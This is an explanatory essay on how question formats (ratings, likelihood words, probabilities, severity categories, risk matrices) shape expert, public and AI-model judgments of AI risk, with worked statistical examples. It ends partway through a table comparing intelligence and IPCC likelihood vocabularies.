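# Ratings, Words or Probabilities: How the Format of the Question Shapes Judgments of AI Risk

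## What are the ways of asking someone how risky AI is?

Elicitation means drawing a judgment out of a person or, more recently, an artificial intelligence (AI) model, with a set question and a set way of answering it. Baret, Révai and colleagues, in a chapter for the OECD on measuring what AI can do, trace the methods to the need to supplement sparse or missing data with expert judgment. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so people who want to know how dangerous AI is have to ask researchers, forecasters, paid raters or the models themselves.

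Respondents may rate the risk of AI from 1 to 5, choose a word such as "unlikely", or state a probability. The format affects what a reader can later do with the answer. People may also answer differently about the same event when the wording or format changes, which psychologists call a framing effect.

### One question, seven answers

Suppose an engineer has thought about whether a disaster caused by AI will kill more than a million people before the end of 2035, and would put the chance at 4% if pressed. Her answer might look like this in each of the common formats.

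| Format | What the respondent has to do | The engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal scale | Rate the chance from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) | 2 |
| Likelihood term | Describe the chance in a word or phrase | "Unlikely" |
| Likelihood term with a range (a hybrid format) | Pick a phrase with numbers attached | "Very unlikely (below 10%)" |
| Numeric probability, as a percentage | Give a number from 0 to 100% | 4% |
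| Numeric probability, as "1 in X" | Fill in the X | 1 in 25 |
| Odds | Divide the chance that it happens by the chance that it does not | 1 to 24 |
| Probabilities over severity categories (a hybrid format) | Spread 100 points over five levels of harm, the top one being more than a million deaths | 10, 20, 40, 26, 4 |

The engineer's rating of 2 shows only that she thinks this disaster is more likely than anything she rated 1 and less likely than anything she rated 3. A colleague with the same belief may tick 1 because he reserves 2 for chances of about one in five.

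"Unlikely" is not much better, because it puts the chance below even but readers differ a good deal on how far below. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, attached ranges to some of its phrases: "unlikely" covered 10–40% and "even chance" 40–60%. Under that scheme, the engineer would have had to choose the next phrase down from "unlikely". Ranges remove that ambiguity, but they put 0.01% and 9% in the same category, and the difference matters a great deal for a disaster of this size.

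The 4%, the 1 in 25 and the odds of 1 to 24 all express the same probability (0.04 divided by 0.96 is 1/24). A reader can call the event twice as likely as one with a 2% probability, or multiply the 4% by the death toll, which gives at least 40,000 expected deaths, and compare that with the cost of a precaution. But a reader can't infer from the 4% how firmly she holds it, since she may have spent a year on the question or guessed. Some researchers therefore ask for a range as well. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked each of 241 AI models for a probability and then for lower and upper bounds on that probability with 90% confidence.

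The spread over severity categories contains the same 4% and adds probabilities for less severe outcomes, including 26 points on death tolls between a hundred and a million. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this format with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defining each level across ten kinds of harm. Under the definitions MIT FutureTech published, more than a million deaths is catastrophic, but so is a financial loss above $100 billion or a total surveillance state. Experts who had several harms in mind had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. Points on "catastrophic" in that study are therefore not a probability of a million deaths and cannot be converted into one. A loss of $50 billion fell into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

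### Levels of measurement

A reader may double a percentage but not a rating. The usual explanation goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorted scales by how freely one could rewrite their numbers without losing information.

The numbers on football shirts are only labels, so any other set of distinct labels would do. Stevens called this a nominal scale. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, so 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could just as well be 1, 2, 3, 4, 10. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. This means 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so four metres is twice two metres, and the ratio is the same in feet.

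A scale's level of measurement determines which statistical comparisons still hold when its categories are renumbered. Suppose three people rate hazard A at 3, 3 and 3, and hazard B at 1, 2 and 5. The means are 3 and 2.67, so A looks worse. Now relabel the top category from 5 to 10, which an ordinal scale permits. B's mean rises to 4.33 and B looks worse, though no rater has changed their mind. The medians are 3 and 2 under either labelling. Stevens concluded that means of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps between categories are unequal, but he did not want to outlaw them because they often led to useful results.

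A 1 to 5 rating is ordinal. Likelihood words are ordinal at best, because "very unlikely" is clearly below "unlikely" but it is hard to say where "possible" belongs. Attaching a range to each word defines its limits but doesn't distinguish between values within the range. The severity format combines two levels of measurement, because the points are probabilities but the categories they are assigned to are only ordered.

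Percentages come closest to the ratio level. Zero means that the event cannot happen, and 4% is twice 2%. Narens and Luce (1986) hold that much the same structure underlies the measurement of probability and of physical quantities such as length. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), however, ask in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* where percentages could fit in Stevens's scheme, given that they have a ceiling as well as a floor. Unlike a length, a 60% chance cannot be doubled. Odds remove the ceiling. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5, and doubling that gives odds of 3, or a 75% chance.

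Velleman and Wilkinson's larger complaint is that letting the scale dictate the statistics does not work in practice. They retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord about a professor who sells football numbers and is accused of giving the first-year students low ones. The numbers are only labels, yet averaging them is a sensible way to test the accusation. Whether a calculation makes sense does seem to depend on the question it has to answer. An average of ratings on a 1-to-5 scale may be good enough to check whether a panel's answers rose between two years, but it cannot support the claim that a hazard with an average of 4 is twice as risky as one with an average of 2.

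Adding more numbers to a rating scale does not turn it into a probability scale. The Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, has asked people to rate their chances of living to a given age from 0 to 10. According to *Risk Ratings that Do Not Measure Probabilities* (2003), the answers behave like probabilities in several respects but not in others, so a 3 can't safely be read as 30%. However, *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* found two seven-point rating scales just as reliable as a scale from 0 to 100, where reliability means how little random error the answers contain. Even when a rating is reliable, a reader may not know what chance a 5 out of 7 stands for.

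### Likelihood, severity and concern

Someone who rates the "risk" of AI-written propaganda 4 out of 5 may think it is nearly certain to happen, think it would be disastrous, or simply be worried about it. Likelihood is the chance that a defined harm happens within a defined time. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Concern is how worried the respondent is, which can depend on likelihood, severity and other things, such as how unfair the harm seems or whether it falls within the respondent's own field.

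Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. Respondents may have rated false information higher only because they think it is more likely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish scenarios people consider especially probable from those they consider especially disastrous.

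Saeri and colleagues distinguished likelihood, severity and concern. They used the points to estimate the likelihood of each level of severity, and separately asked experts to name the three areas of risk that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth out of 24 for concern and twentieth for severity. Part of that gap may arise because every expert picked top concerns, but only those with relevant knowledge rated the severity of a given risk.

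Even when a question asks for the probability of each severity level, a summary can combine the answers into one number that hides how they differ. Saeri and colleagues also report a mean severity out of 5 for each risk. An expert who puts all 100 points on level 3 has a mean of 3, and so does one who puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". In their results, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both have a mean of 3.49, but the average probability of catastrophe is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. A risk matrix, the grid that many organisations use to combine a likelihood category and a severity category into one risk level, also loses information, because anyone who sees only the final "high" or "medium" can't recover the two separate judgments.

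### Who answers

Experts mostly estimate the chance of some future outcome or the year by which something will be possible. They may fill in a questionnaire once, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, which used ratings, phrases, plain probabilities and probabilities adding up to 100%. Or they may take part in a Delphi study, as in the work of Saeri and colleagues, where experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own.

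Human raters read what an AI model has written, often for pay, and mark how harmful it is, typically by choosing a category or a point on a short scale. Because the text is in front of them, they mostly judge severity. Asking them for a probability makes sense only for a specific event, such as a reader following instructions in the text and getting hurt.

AI models have lately become respondents too, both grading other models' outputs and making forecasts. Kauk asked the 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, a question Grace and colleagues had put to researchers. The researchers could enter any number, and their median was 5%. The models had to give a number between 0 and 1, and their median was 10%. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted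 version by choosing a range, and the median fell in the 40–60% range. These three figures don't isolate the effect of the format, because the population also changed each time and the Harvard question added the word "unimpeded". Kauk also warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments, because they probably reflect the training data, including published polls of experts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

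With numeric probabilities it is possible, in principle, to find out later how good they were. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should occur. The Brier score measures accuracy forecast by forecast. It takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle a long quarrel among meteorologists about what makes a weather forecast good. In the form that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives, it is

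Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of events, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

Suppose one of five events happens. Ana gave each event a 20% chance. Her squared error is 0.04 for each of the four events that didn't happen and 0.64 for the one that did, which totals 0.80 and gives her a score of 0.16. Ben gave 80% to the event that happened and 10% to each of the others, so his total is 0.08 and his score is 0.016. Ana is perfectly calibrated, since one in five of her 20% events happened (though five events are far too few to judge calibration in practice). Ben's score is still ten times lower, and so better, because he distinguished the event that happened from those that didn't. Someone who rated the five events from 1 to 5 would have no probability to enter as f in the formula.

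For AI catastrophes, o is not yet known, so the engineer's 4% can't be scored until the disaster happens or 2035 ends. If 2035 ends without the disaster, she scores 0.0016, a colleague who said 0.1% scores 0.000001, and another who said 20% scores 0.04. The lowest estimate gets the best score, but all three thought the disaster unlikely, so its absence does little to show which of them judged the danger correctly. Calibration is even harder to measure because it requires many comparable events. In the case of extinction, nobody would be left to calculate a score.

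The obvious substitute is to score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. These are all short-term questions on topics such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on them. The groups' estimates of existential risk from AI had differed by roughly a factor of ten, and the near-term scores give little reason to trust one group's estimate over the other's.

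## What does a rating on an ordered scale keep, and what does it lose?

A rating of 2 can't go into the Brier formula, but it does have a place in an order. The statistics blog post *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) describes this kind of data as keeping an ordering "but nothing more". Changing the numbers assigned to the ratings, even with their order kept, can therefore reverse which of two averages is higher. How easily this happens depends on the pattern of the answers.

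Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, imagine asking 100 Marines and 100 college students how often they feel sad.

| | Never (1) | Rarely (2) | Sometimes (3) | Often (4) | Always (5) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 2.75 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 | 3.62 |

The students look sadder. Now relabel "always" as 20. The Marines' mean becomes 7.25 and the students' 6.62, so the Marines look sadder.

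A group's mean equals the value of the lowest label plus, for each step up the scale, the size of the step times the share of people who rated above it. The students' share exceeds the Marines' by 35, 38 and 24 percentage points at the first three steps and falls short by 10 points at the last. If every step is 1, the students' mean is higher by 0.35 + 0.38 + 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.87. If the first three steps stay at 1 and the last is larger than 9.7, the Marines' mean is higher.

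If the students had been ahead at every step, no relabelling could have reversed the order. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance, and Schnuerch and colleagues recommend checking for it before comparing any summary of two groups. Switching from means to a test based on ranks does not avoid the problem, because a larger share of Marines than of students is never sad, and a larger share is also always sad.

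### How unequal are the steps?

How worrying a reversal is depends on how people use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in the UK and the US to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to set sliders to show how far apart they had taken the categories to be. Their index of unevenness runs from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (a single step covers the whole range). It averaged 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. By the same formula, the least uneven relabelling that would reverse the comparison between the Marines and the students scores about 0.66, so that reversal looks far-fetched for a question about feelings.

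Other results are more fragile. Kaiser and Lepinteur reran the analyses in 73 papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates. For about 60% of the estimates, some order-preserving relabelling of the scale could reverse the sign, and for about 25%, a relabelling as mild as the ones people actually use could do so. Roughly 95% of the estimates significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any relabelling. But ratios, such as how much income makes up for unemployment, varied substantially even under plausible relabellings.

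Severity scales for disasters are a harder case, because their designers often make the steps unequal on purpose. If each of five categories stands for ten times as many deaths as the one below, the index is about 0.87. Suppose the table above showed severity ratings of two hazards, on a scale where each category is five times as bad as the one below. Averaging the ranks would still give 2.75 and 3.62, but averaging the harms, with the bottom category as 1, would give about 202 and 185, reversing the order. The average rank here roughly reflects the typical order of magnitude people have in mind. But it is a poor guide to expected harm, which depends mostly on the few people who expect the worst.

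### The ordered-probit model

Researchers still average ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, which use ordered answer categories. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, such as a t test, which treats the labels as measured quantities. The teaching notes *Ordinal Models* give the number of articles as 68. Liddell and Kruschke show that applying metric models to ordinal data can produce false alarms (a difference where there is none), misses (no difference where there is one) and inversions (a difference in the wrong direction).

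They recommend the ordered-probit model instead. It assumes that each rater's judgment is a point on a continuous line that nobody observes, and that these points follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Thresholds cut the line into categories, so a five-point scale has four of them, τ₁ to τ₄. A judgment between τ₂ and τ₃ produces a rating of 3. The probability of any rating k is then

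P(rating = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the outermost thresholds, τ₀ and τ₅, are minus and plus infinity. The analyst looks for the values that best reproduce the observed counts and compares hazards by μ rather than by average rating. The thresholds need not be equally spaced.

All three errors appear even when they are. Put the thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 and take four hazards.

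| Hazard | True mean (μ) | Spread of opinion (σ) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 1.68 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 2.03 |
| C | 1.2 | 2 | 1.87 |
| D | 0.8 | 2 | 1.68 |

A and B have the same true mean, but B's average rating is higher (a false alarm). C has a lower true mean than A but a higher average rating (an inversion). D's true mean is well below A's, but their average ratings match (a miss). These errors occur because nobody can answer below 1, so wide disagreement about a hazard that most people consider minor can only push its average up. Many AI hazards probably fit that description. Averaging answers to several questions doesn't help, according to Liddell and Kruschke, and a metric analysis offers no sure way of detecting these errors.

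The ordered-probit model can also give surprising answers. In a blog post, *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), Kruschke compares the star ratings of two films and finds that the model and a t test disagree about which is better. A reader objected that he would pick the film the model ranks lower, because it differed mainly in having more four-star ratings and fewer one-star ratings. Kruschke replied that the latent mean isn't the only guide to quality, and that film ratings are hard to interpret because reviewers are self-selected.

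The ordered-probit model's deeper limitation is that it assumes the hidden judgments are normally distributed. Stretching the upper part of the hidden line leaves every rating the same but changes the means of the hidden judgments and may reverse their order. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that ordered-probit models therefore face much the same objection as averages, whereas comparisons of medians avoid it. The usual version also assumes that both groups share the same thresholds. If specialists reserve a 5 for extinction and the public gives a 5 to mass unemployment, their different uses of the scale will look like a difference in judgment. The model handles floors, ceilings and unequal categories, which is a good reason to prefer it to a t test, but it can't recover distances that the raters never gave. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for fitting such models in the free statistical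 software R.

### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

Risk matrices add a second problem because they combine two ratings. A matrix might have three likelihood bands, ranked 1 (under 1%), 2 (1 to 10%) and 3 (10 to 33%), and five severity bands that rise tenfold, from 1 (under 10 deaths) to 5 (over 10,000 deaths). Many organisations multiply the two ranks.

| Hazard | Likelihood rank | Severity rank | Score | Expected deaths |
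|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of 50 deaths | 3 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.5% chance of a million deaths | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 |

The hazard with the lower score has 333 times as many expected deaths. This happens partly because the top severity band has no upper limit, so 11,000 deaths and a million deaths both get a 5, and partly because the score multiplies the ranks. When each band is about ten times the one below, the ranks behave like logarithms. Multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms, so the ranks should be added. Adding them gives 5 and 6, which is the right order, though a one-point gap doesn't show that the hazards differ by a factor of 333.

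The direction of the numbering can also change which risk ranks as worse. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices. In 25 of them a higher score meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower score did. If the example is renumbered so that 1 is the worst band on each axis, the 30% hazard scores 1 × 4 = 4 and the 0.5% hazard scores 3 × 1 = 3. Low scores are now bad, so the 0.5% hazard, with its million deaths, ranks as the worse risk. Thomas and his co-authors also found that small changes to the band boundaries could reorder the risks.

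Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that careful design does not fully prevent such failures. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It gives hazards of very different size the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, and rates some smaller risks higher than larger ones.

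Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry of a risk matrix. The horizontal axis shows impact and the vertical axis shows probability, both from 0 to 1, and risk is defined as their product. Hazards with the same risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher impact has to go with a lower probability. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curves always cut across cells, and no colouring can give equal risks equal colours everywhere.

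Cox therefore proposed three weaker conditions. Every red hazard should be worse than every green one, a small increase in probability and impact should not turn green straight into red, and equal risks should share a colour at the extremes. For a three-by-three grid with three colours, the only scheme that meets these conditions is green along the left column and bottom row, red in the top right corner and yellow elsewhere. Even with this grid, a smaller risk can get a worse rating than a larger one. If the cells are equal in size, a hazard with probability 0.3 and impact 0.95 is green and has a risk of 0.285, but one with 0.35 on both axes is yellow and has a risk of only 0.12.

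Every hazard in the lowest probability band, the bottom row, is green however bad it would be, because the band runs down to zero and so includes risks too small to matter. This is a problem for anyone worried about an unlikely catastrophe. Narrower bands at the bottom would help if people can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

### When likelihood and severity pull apart

The most damaging case arises when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones. Cox illustrated it with a two-by-two matrix and hazards whose frequency equals a constant minus their severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and both axes are divided at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is high on one axis and low on the other, so the matrix rates it "medium". Its risk, which is frequency times severity, is 0.09. A hazard with 0.375 on both axes is rated "low", but its risk is 0.14.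 Every "medium" hazard in this example has a risk below 0.125, and every "low" one has a risk of at least 0.125. Someone who deals with the medium hazards first therefore gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while choosing at random would get about half of them right. For this reason, Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for such hazards.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested for Cox's problem in real hazards, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of correlation that can produce this problem. Yet the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. The researchers got a reversal only after adding four hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. Range compression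 did occur in the real data, where the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk.

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using risk matrices, but only to inform decisions. Their test was fairly undemanding because it involved only 12 hazards and none reached the highest risk categories, probably because blood services had already dealt with the worst dangers. They also expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many if not most uses of a matrix, since risk management has made hazards with serious consequences rarer. AI hazards seem likely to follow this pattern, ranging from common, less serious ones such as misleading chatbot answers to improbable, extreme ones such as human extinction.

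Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, goes further than Cox, listing 24 problems and proposing to replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. In an example he takes from Cox, a US military standard would rate a fuel leak of one ounce five times an hour "medium" and a leak of ten pounds once a week "high", although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. This is a strong argument for quantitative methods where someone can measure the leak. But organisations often use a matrix when they have no such measurements, and the alternative is then an expert's guess at the numbers, which may be badly wrong too. Still, a guess of a 0.5% chance of a million deaths would have been enough to avoid the mistake in the worked example.

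### Designing the scale

How much information a rating loses depends partly on the design of the scale. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. In one, people saw two flood risks in either a matrix or a short paragraph of text and answered 18 questions comparing risks. Those who saw the standard matrix averaged 7.60 correct answers and those who saw the text averaged 7.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

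In the other experiment, Sutherland and colleagues varied the numbers on the categories. Everyone learned that each level was five times greater than the one before, but some people saw the labels 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. People who saw 1 to 5 averaged 7.61 correct answers, while those who saw the other labels averaged 10.39. The improvement remained after the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels. People with the unfamiliar labels did slightly worse at reading a hazard's position, but that drawback seems small compared with the improvement. The result suggests that telling people once that a scale is uneven helps little if its labels look even.

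The University of Cambridge's Winton Centre found that colours also affect judgments: people preferred to move a risk into a cell of a different colour, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

More categories seem to add less than one might expect. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that a life satisfaction scale with separate categories and a continuous one were related to people's circumstances in nearly identical ways. That fits the earlier finding that seven-point scales were as reliable as a scale from 0 to 100. For severity, the number of categories also matters because it determines where the open-ended top band begins. One matrix described in JPT labels every loss above $20 million "catastrophic", so it can't distinguish a loss just over $20 million from one of $50 billion.

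Krisper points out that an odd number of categories gives people a neutral midpoint, while an even number forces them to lean one way. On a likelihood scale, a 3 out of 5 could mean "a moderate chance" or "I have no idea", and a separate "don't know" option would distinguish the two. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Krisper suggests adding a category more extreme than anyone needs, so that people will use the one below it. However, a 5 on the new scale doesn't mean the same as a 5 on the old one.

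Habits of this kind, which psychologists call response styles, differ from person to person. The Marines who answered "never" or "always" might have extreme moods or might just prefer the ends of the scale, and one question isn't enough to tell which. For life satisfaction, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that differences in how people spaced the categories were mostly unrelated to their observable characteristics. Such differences would add noise to a comparison between groups without favouring either one. Whether the same is true of AI researchers and the general public is an open question.

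### The case for ratings

Ratings are quick to give. The international standard for risk assessment that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists ease of use and rapid ranking as the strengths of a matrix. It also says that the scales are hard to define unambiguously and that raters vary a good deal. Some of the time that respondents save therefore has to go into writing definitions, because without them readers can't be sure what the answers mean.

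People also favour ratings because they hope fewer respondents will give up partway through. This is plausible, since ticking a box takes less thought than estimating a probability. But testing it requires assigning formats at random and counting who quits, and the experiments described above weren't designed to do that. Sutherland and colleagues excluded everyone who did not finish.

A better argument for ordered scales is that some harms have no natural unit. People can't count lost dignity or damaged trust in elections the way they count deaths, but they can often say which of two cases is worse. An ordered scale with a written description of each level uses that ability. For example, a British health service scale that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted runs from injuries needing little or no treatment, through extra days in hospital, to death. Using one scale for several kinds of harm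 is harder, as with the 1 to 5 severity scale in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, because anyone who puts two different harms on the same level has decided that they are about equally bad. The argument also applies only to severity. Likelihood has a natural unit even when the harm does not, so the argument gives no reason to rate likelihood from 1 to 5.

People may be able to rank risks reliably even when they cannot judge their size. The wellbeing research partly supports this, because the direction of strong effects survived relabelling much better than their relative size did. If one hazard is ahead of another at every step of the scale, it ranks higher however the steps are labelled. But this holds only for one scale at a time. Rankings by likelihood and by severity can both be correct, and multiplying the ranks can still place a risk with 15 expected deaths above one with 5,000.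 The UK's National Risk Register avoids part of this problem by attaching probability ranges to its likelihood categories, though it leaves impact as an ordinal scale.

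## How differently do people understand "likely" and "unlikely"?

Probability ranges like those in the UK's National Risk Register address a problem that American intelligence analysts ran into in March 1951, when they issued an estimate calling an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had assumed the odds were much lower.

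Kent sat on the board that had approved the estimate, so he asked the other members what they had meant. Although they had all agreed on the wording, the lowest odds anyone gave were 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) calls this an illusion of communication, in which people assume that everyone else understands the words as they do.

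To give the phrases fixed meanings, Kent and a colleague first tried to attach odds to each of eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five terms.

| Term | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
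| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

The table has gaps, with no term for a 15% chance or a 1% chance. Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and insisted that writers never modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility". His proposal met with laughter and opposition, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

### How far apart are the readings?

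The average number people assign to most of these words differs only modestly from study to study. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) found this by compiling 20 studies in which students, physicians, science writers and others put numbers on 52 expressions.

Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule for modifiers. Adding "very" halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and a negation such as "un-" puts the new word half as far from 0 as the original was from 100. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from 100, then "very likely" means 85%, "unlikely" 15% and "very unlikely" 7.5%.

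By this rule "unlikely" means less than 30%, which would be the mirror image of "likely". Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same asymmetry in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, where most positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. Someone who calls a disaster "not likely" because its chance is 30% may therefore lead readers to think the chance is half that.

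"Possible" was the main exception to the stable averages. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report that people's readings of the word had two peaks, one near zero and one near 50%. The human average of about 37% describes neither group well. The two peaks may arise because some people use "possible" to mean only that something can't be ruled out, while others mean that it could easily happen. The AI models in the study also disagreed more about "possible" than about any other word.

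Individual readers differ a good deal in how they understand likelihood terms, even when the averages are stable. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article to Kent's, reported a survey showing general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people, mostly Australians, to interpret four terms as used in intelligence reports. Best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had standard deviations of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is awkward for people who study catastrophes, because they need the negative terms most.

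The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person mostly uses probability words consistently, although some studies dispute this. One person may always use "likely" for anything above 50%, and another only for chances above 75%. An AI researcher who moves from "unlikely" to "likely" between two surveys has therefore probably changed her mind, but two researchers who choose different words in the same survey may mean the same probability.

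### Why the same word shifts in meaning

Some of the variation comes from context. Wintle and colleagues note that even weather forecasters, who are trained to match certain phrases to certain numbers, vary as much as anyone else when the context changes.

Part of the context is the event's base rate, which is how often such events happen anyway. Readers use a word like "likely" to narrow down what they already believed about the event. If a reader thinks "likely" could mean anything from 55 to 80%, he will probably settle near the top of that range when the forecast is for rain in a wet month, and near the bottom when it is for rain in a desert.

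One result from Budescu and colleagues fits this account. They had 223 people read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Readers gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about rising temperatures on the most extreme nights and days than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level, perhaps because they already found warmer nights more believable. The researchers pointed to the vagueness of "most extreme", but acknowledged that other differences between the events could matter. Overall, they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so context seems to matter less than differences between readers.

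Patt and Schrag, cited by Budescu and colleagues, showed that speakers and their audiences interpret probability words differently, and that their interpretations vary with the severity of the event. Patt and Schrag suspected that this could lead the public to underestimate the chances in IPCC reports.

The severity of an outcome could plausibly raise or lower the probability that people take a word to mean. A patient told that he will "possibly" lose his sight may suspect the doctor of softening bad news, and so take the word to mean a higher chance than it would for a mild rash. Someone who thinks that people exaggerate grave dangers will take it to mean a lower chance. Readers of warnings about AI might well differ in the same way. The health review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021) allowed for this problem by analysing mild and severe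 outcomes separately.

The third influence is the direction of the phrase. "A small chance" and "some possibility" draw attention to the event happening, while "unlikely" and "quite uncertain" draw attention to it not happening. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its success was "quite uncertain", though a control group had given the two phrases the same numeric probability. Assigning each phrase a fixed number would not remove this effect, because the phrases led people to different decisions about the same probability.

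In a note to his table, Kent wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that an analyst who follows the table and calls it "improbable" will sound much more dismissive than intended. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) cites evidence that people even associate "unlikely" with things that do not happen at all. For instance, when asked for an "improbable" exam grade, they tend to name one that nobody has received, although a grade that a few students received would fit the word better. A paper by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) applies the criticism to climate reports in its title, *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*.

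### Two official vocabularies

Institutions have kept trying to standardize what these words mean, which Kent could not do. Two of the best-known schemes are the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which governs American intelligence reports, and the IPCC's likelihood scale. The directive is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The IPCC scale appears in this form in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

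| Directive 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

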